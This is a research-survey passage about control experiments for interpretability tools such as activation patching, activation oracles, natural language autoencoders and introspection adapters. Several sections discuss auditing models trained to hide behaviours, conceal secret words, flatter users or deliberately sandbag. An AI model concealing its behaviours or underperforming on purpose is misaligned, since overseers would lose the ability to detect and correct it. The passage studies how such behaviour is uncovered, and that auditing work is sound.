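A control task randomizes the labels but not the input, while a random-input control does the reverse. Researchers can also keep the probe and replace the network it reads. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a training method, RECAP, that makes the words of a text easier to decode from a model's activations. The same decoder performed at chance level, 0.03, on a matched model without this training, so the decoder alone could not have produced the success with RECAP.

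### Replacing values inside the network

*Activation patching* applies the replacement to an internal value instead of the slot. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, stores an activation from the first run, and inserts it at the same place in the second. If $S$ is the network's score for the first input's answer, the effect is

$$R=\frac{S_{\text{patched}}-S_{\text{second}}}{S_{\text{first}}-S_{\text{second}}},$$

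which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the first answer. *Resample ablation* inserts an activation from a randomly chosen example and measures the damage, so it is the internal counterpart of a swapped signal. Optimal ablation, which inserts the least harmful constant, belongs to the same family.

Results inside the network can differ from results at the slot because a signal may take several routes. Suppose the slot's content $s$ reaches the output through two components, $u$ and $v$, which both copy it. Let the real signal be 1 and the substitute 0:

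| Network's output | Nothing replaced | Only $u$ replaced | Whole slot replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u - v$ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| $\max(u, v)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, patching $u$ changes the output even though the two routes cancel and the signal has no overall effect. In the bottom row, each component backs up the other, so patching either one alone would suggest that the signal doesn't matter. Patching is useful for finding the route a signal takes, but replacing the signal at the slot is a better test of whether the network needs it.

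Activation patching also needs random controls. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) transfers activations from a run with written reasoning into a run without it, one attention head at a time. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. The control inserts random vectors in every head, ranks the heads by how well these patches work, and then patches the best ones together. It has to repeat the selection because, among hundreds of heads, some random patches will improve the score by chance. A control that skipped the ranking would underestimate how large that improvement can be.

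*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) uses a wider set of substitutes. It tests whether one language model can use activations translated from another. When the researchers passed the receiving model's own activations through the insertion code, the score stayed at exactly 0.0884, which shows that the code itself did no damage. Random vectors of the same norm reduced the score to zero. A third control swapped the translated activations between prompts of equal length, but 13 prompts had no partner and received their own activations back, so the researchers repeated the swap on the 383 prompts that had partners. Experimenters who restrict swaps to similar examples should check for self-swaps, which make the signal look less important than it is.

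*Causal scrubbing*, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a more detailed claim. The researcher states which feature each part of the network computes, then replaces that part's activation with one from another example that has the same feature. If the claim is right, the score should not drop. For the translator, the claim might be that the photograph matters only through the kind of glasses it shows. Replacing one picture of spectacles with another should then leave the score unharmed, whatever else is in the picture. An ordinary swapped-signal control tests the simplest claim of this type, that nothing in the signal matters. Wei and colleagues in effect tested a more specific claim when they exchanged CALR's latent tokens between problems with the same intermediate result.

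### How much of the credit goes to sound?

*Attribution* methods divide the credit for an output among the inputs. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) applies one of these methods to language models that accept sound, using test questions from MuChoMusic, a set of 1,187 multiple-choice questions about pieces of music. MuChoMusic's developers had already found that replacing the music with noise or silence barely changed such models' scores.

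The method, MM-SHAP, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. It reveals the inputs one at a time in a random order, records how much each one changes the score of the model's answer, and averages over many orders. With only two inputs, audio $A$ and text $T$, the audio's value is

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[f(A)-f(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[f(A,T)-f(T)\big],$$

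where $f$ is the score when the model receives only the inputs in brackets. A random-input control resembles the second difference alone, because the text is present throughout. Suppose either input is enough for the answer, so that $f$ is 1 if the model has the audio, the text or both, and 0 if it has neither. The audio's value is then ½ and so is the text's, even though silencing the audio would change nothing.

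Morais and Fuentes divided the recording into as many segments as the question has text tokens and silenced the segments one by one. To obtain the audio's share, they added up the absolute values for all the segments and divided by the total for audio and text. They tested the models with and without a worked example before each question:

| Model | Accuracy with example | Accuracy without | Audio share with example | Audio share without |
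|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| MU-LLaMA | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The more accurate model drew less on the audio. MU-LLaMA's contributions were split evenly between audio and text, but it answered only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This can happen partly because the shares are calculated from absolute values. If two audio segments contribute 2 and −2 while two words contribute 1 each, the audio's share is 4/6, even though its contributions cancel out. Morais and Fuentes found that MU-LLaMA's negative contributions were as strong as its positive ones.

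Audio contributed a smaller share to Qwen-Audio's answers, but that contribution was better targeted at the relevant sounds. In one question about a sound effect, the segments that contributed most to the word "bell" included the moment when a bell rings. Other questions about a single sound gave similar results, so Morais and Fuentes conclude that the model does not discard the audio. The evidence is limited because they identified only 13 such questions and selected many of them from those the models had answered correctly.

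These findings are compatible with the noise result. Noise left the scores almost unchanged, so the models hardly relied on the audio for their accuracy, but MM-SHAP shows that their outputs were still sensitive to it. The benchmark may also be a poor test of listening. Morais and Fuentes cite work showing that text-only language models do as well on it as audio models, because two of the four options are often easy to rule out. Choosing at random between the remaining two would give 50%, more than Qwen-Audio achieved. When they asked Qwen-Audio to describe the music instead, the audio's share rose to 0.73.

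MM-SHAP also depends on a substitute, which in this study was silence. Morais and Fuentes note that white noise or an average of the neighbouring segments might also work, and that no one has settled which is neutral.

### Random networks as a test of the tools

Researchers have also used randomization to test interpretability tools. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues examined *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones and computed the maps again. Some methods produced quite different maps, as they should, but others, such as guided backpropagation, highlighted much the same outlines as before. A map that stays much the same without the trained weights can't explain what the network learned, even if it looks sensible.

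A similar problem has since appeared with *sparse autoencoders*, modules trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction represents a recognisable concept. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained them on transformers with random weights and found that the directions' automated interpretability scores were close to those for trained transformers. One reason may be that text is highly structured, and even a random network gives similar activations to similar words. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of the autoencoder random instead, and these autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on several common measures.

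The trained network or trained autoencoder in these experiments corresponds to the intended signal in an input-replacement test. If a score stays the same without it, a high score is not evidence of anything the network or autoencoder learned. The autoencoder may still find real concepts in a trained network, but showing this requires a different measure.

### Noise that a model can detect

Random noise can act as a signal to a language model. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues gave two sentences to each of four models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They disturbed the model's activations on one sentence, at every layer, by adding Gaussian noise or applying dropout, then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. When the disturbance was strong enough, all four models chose correctly about 80% of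 the time or more, and the two Qwen models were always right.

To test whether the disturbance pushed the models to name the disturbed sentence whatever the question, the researchers asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about dogs. A model that always did so would score about 50%, because the disturbed sentence was the right answer half the time. Over a range of disturbance strengths, each model could locate the disturbance and still answer more than 95% of the easy questions correctly.

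Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B showed signs of doing it without labelled examples, and it was strongly biased towards the word "dropout". Even at the highest strength, it correctly identified only 15.5% of noise cases. With the synonyms "masking" and "jitter", it identified 89.6%.

So when noise in a slot lowers a model's score, the model may be reacting to the noise as well as to the missing content. Fornasiere and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how often this happens in random-input controls, because they added the disturbance to genuine activations instead of replacing them. If the score doesn't drop under noise, this concern doesn't make the result less informative.

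### Modules that describe activations in words

A *verbalizer* is a language model that receives activations from another model, the target, and describes them in words. Here the verbalizer is the main network, the target's activations are the intended signal in the input slot, and a question such as "What is this person's favourite food?" is the main input. As with brain-to-text decoders, the main network can write a plausible answer whatever the slot contains.

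*Activation oracles*, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) present in *Activation Oracles*, are verbalizers trained to answer many kinds of questions. The prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the system adds an activation $v$ from the target to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The scaling gives every inserted vector the same length as $h$. The oracle learns from about a million examples, which include questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and the task of predicting words just before or after the activations.

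That last task can teach a shortcut called *text inversion*, in which the oracle uses the activations to reconstruct the text the target was reading, then answers from that text as any language model could. A noise control would show that the oracle relies on the activations, but the user would learn nothing beyond what the text already reveals. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this shortcut and adds a second confound, that the oracle can sometimes answer from its own knowledge.

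Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested both possibilities. By "privileged" information they mean what an observer can learn from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They used questions about facts, such as a country's currency, and compared two verbalizers with a plain language model that received the text but no activations. LIT is a trained verbalizer and Patchscopes an untrained one. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact:

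| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, with activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, with activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Answering the questions therefore didn't require access to the target's internals. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations. They gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama, which again scored about 0.64 on average. LIT could therefore have reached its score by reconstructing the text, though this result doesn't show that it works this way.

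Li and colleagues then fine-tuned target models on facts about invented people, which no verbalizer could already have learned. When the facts fitted the people's names, LIT named the right country in 72% of cases. When the facts were shuffled among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, so most of its correct answers had come from clues in the names. When the foods and countries were invented too, both verbalizers scored zero.

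Finally, Li and colleagues reversed the roles and trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on the invented facts. LIT still scored 0.27 on average over six attributes, and Patchscopes 0.37. The scores were no higher in a comparable test where the target had been trained on the facts too, at 0.24 and 0.35. Their claim that a faithful verbalizer would have scored zero without the target's training is too strict. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a verbalizer that had learned only the list could guess right at least a tenth of the time, and Patchscopes gets credit if any of its many outputs contains the answer. But lucky guesses would inflate the scores in both tests, so they don't explain why training the target on the facts failed to raise them.

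### The developers' replies

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on shuffled facts about invented people, giving the target only "My name is" followed by a name. The oracles had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. On three openly available models, they answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles also identified a secret word that a target was trained to hint at but never output with 21% accuracy, compared with 4% for earlier interpretability tools.

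These results are good evidence that some information passes from the target's weights through the activations to the oracle, since neither the text nor the oracle's training contained the answers. The size of the effect is less clear, because a model without oracle training may score badly if it can't handle the format. The gap between 5% and 14% could therefore come partly from learning how to answer, as well as from reading the activations better. Giving the trained oracle the activations for a different person's name would separate the two effects.

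Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, accept that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate, and designed training questions to resist it. They had a language model split a target's written reasoning into two parts and ask a question about the second part that might be answerable from the first part's activations but not from its text. Replacing the older question set with these questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. They report that their oracles still often invent details. Repeating a question helps, at least on the secret-word task, where single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, which happened for only about a fifth of the items, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time.

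They also found that an oracle can pick up information that its accuracy doesn't reflect. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic (flattering the user), the original oracle almost always answered "No", and its accuracy was 0.50. Yet the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" ranked a sycophantic example above an honest one 83% of the time. A random-input control that measured only accuracy would have found no reliance on the input, because accuracy was already at chance with the real input.

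An oracle can also fail to read available information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that an oracle trained on top of a model with a hidden word recovered very little of that word. An oracle's failure to recover information is therefore weak evidence that the activations contain nothing of interest.

### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) makes dependence on the activations part of the training goal. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. A description counts as good if the reconstruction is accurate (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). If the description didn't depend on the activation, the second copy could only guess an average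 activation, so training discourages such descriptions.

Text inversion remains possible, because repeating the nearby text can also help rebuild an activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tested autoencoders on fine-tuned models that conceal a secret word. The word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the autoencoders were trained only on the original models.

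Such a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the explanations mention a word that is not the secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this in a related test by counting how often the descriptions for each model mentioned every other model's word. Most wrong words were rare, but for one target model "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it was wrong. A mention of "book" is therefore weak evidence that it is the secret, and averaging its results with those for the other words would make the method look better than it is.

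True statements can also be a small part of a fluent description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports that 44% of a verbalizer's statements about which words were in the text were right on the model trained with RECAP, compared with 6% on the ordinary control model. Even on the RECAP model, the verbalizer missed much of what was there. A probe that named as many of the words had a precision of about 80%, compared with 44% to 63% for the verbalizer.

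### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train a model to describe its own habits. They start with one base model $M$ and fine-tune many copies, each with a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or playing down fire risks. Then they train a single LoRA module $A$ that works with all the copies. If $\Delta_i$ is the weight change that gave copy $i$ its behaviour, the adapter minimizes

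$$L(A) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{M\oplus\Delta_i\oplus A}(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is a question such as "Are there any specific peculiarities that might impact your response behavior?", $y$ is a true description of the behaviour, and $\oplus$ means applying a weight change. A second training stage rewards accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

No activations enter from outside, so the intended signal here is $\Delta_i$. The adapter should make the model describe whatever $\Delta_i$ taught it, including behaviours absent from the adapter's training data. Shenoy and colleagues tested this on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. An automated investigator identified the behaviour within ten guesses in 59% of cases with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with activation oracles.

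The obvious substitute for $\Delta_i$ is no change, which means putting the adapter on the base model. Shenoy and colleagues report that the base model then tends to describe behaviours from the adapter's training set that it does not have. A confident description therefore does not prove that a model has the behaviour. Their summary, also called *Introspection Adapters*, notes that the share of correct descriptions measures only true positives.

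One of their tests does include a rate of false alarms. Two models from the UK AI Security Institute had learned to *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform. With the adapter, they claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models without that behaviour. Suppose one model in ten sandbags. A single claim of sandbagging would then be true with probability

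$$\frac{0.1\times0.330}{0.1\times0.330+0.9\times0.158}\approx 0.19.$$

This is about twice the starting probability but far from a diagnosis. The details were also mostly wrong. The responses typically described a password and a school-like subject area in the style of the adapter's training examples, so their wording seems to have come from that training even when the general idea came from the model. Shenoy and colleagues caution that the sandbagging models may share other features with the training set, and note that they had no harmless fine-tuned models of this size for comparison.

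They support the claim that the knowledge comes from the model, not the adapter, with results from very small adapters for Qwen3-14B. A rank-1 LoRA in a single layer adds $b\,(a\cdot h)$ to that layer's output, which is a fixed direction $b$ scaled by one number that depends on the input. This adapter reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. They also tried a *bias vector*, a fixed list of numbers added at layer 20 regardless of the model or the question. It raised the rate of correct descriptions to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter.

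A constant vector can't contain information about a particular copy's behaviour. If it makes the copies describe different behaviours correctly, the differences must come from the copies. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the vector switches the model into an "introspection mode". But it could also make every copy name behaviours that are common in the test, and some of those answers would be right. The multiple of 2.38 alone can't show which explanation is correct. It also doesn't imply that the descriptions were often correct, since Qwen3 models without an adapter gave correct descriptions less than 10% of the time in a related experiment.

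Two further experiments support the idea that the adapter uncovers existing knowledge. In one, Shenoy and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which converts a model's intermediate activations into words as if they were its final output. They applied it to a model trained to add caution labels to every sentence. Without the adapter, words related to this behaviour appeared in the middle layers but faded before the output. With the adapter, they persisted to the last layer. This is a single case, and like a probe, it mainly shows that the information is present.

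In the other experiment, the base model had the hidden behaviour throughout the adapter's training, but no training example described it. With the adapter, models correctly described two such behaviours in 8% and 10% of responses. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 0% for the same models without an adapter. Since adapted models also report behaviours they don't have, a fairer baseline would be how often an adapted model without the behaviour gives the same description.

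Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge the high rate of false reports and list better training and the option to abstain as possible remedies. They also say they don't claim introspection in the strict sense of privileged access to facts about oneself.

### Substitutions that separate the sources

A correct description can come from the target's internals, the text it was reading, the question, or the describing module's own training. Noise in the slot can expose a module that ignores activations entirely, but it can't detect text inversion. More specific replacements can:

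| Replacement | Conclusion if descriptions are as accurate as before |
|---|---|
| Activations from an unrelated text | The question or the module's training is enough |
| The text itself, with no activations | The task doesn't require the target's internals |
| The same text, processed by a target without the relevant knowledge | The knowledge didn't come from the target |
| For an adapter, a copy of the model with a different behaviour | The adapter's training is enough |

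Each comparison should keep the original example's correct answer. In the last row, for instance, the experimenter counts how often the adapter still reports tidal pools after the switch from the model that mentions them to one that plays down fire risks.

A predicted change in the answer is again more specific evidence than a drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues propose collecting questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently when given the same text. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, neither the text nor its own knowledge can easily explain the switch. A stricter version would use two targets that learned conflicting facts, for example that an invented person's favourite food is pizza or that it is sushi, and swap their activations while keeping the text and question fixed. The verbalizer should give the answer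 learned by whichever target supplied the activations.

The same design works for adapters, with the exchange applied to $\Delta_i$. AuditBench contains 14 behaviours across 56 models, so a table of reported against true behaviours would show whether the reports change with the model. It would also show any behaviour that the adapter often reports for models that don't have it, just as the autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned "book" for models with a different secret word.
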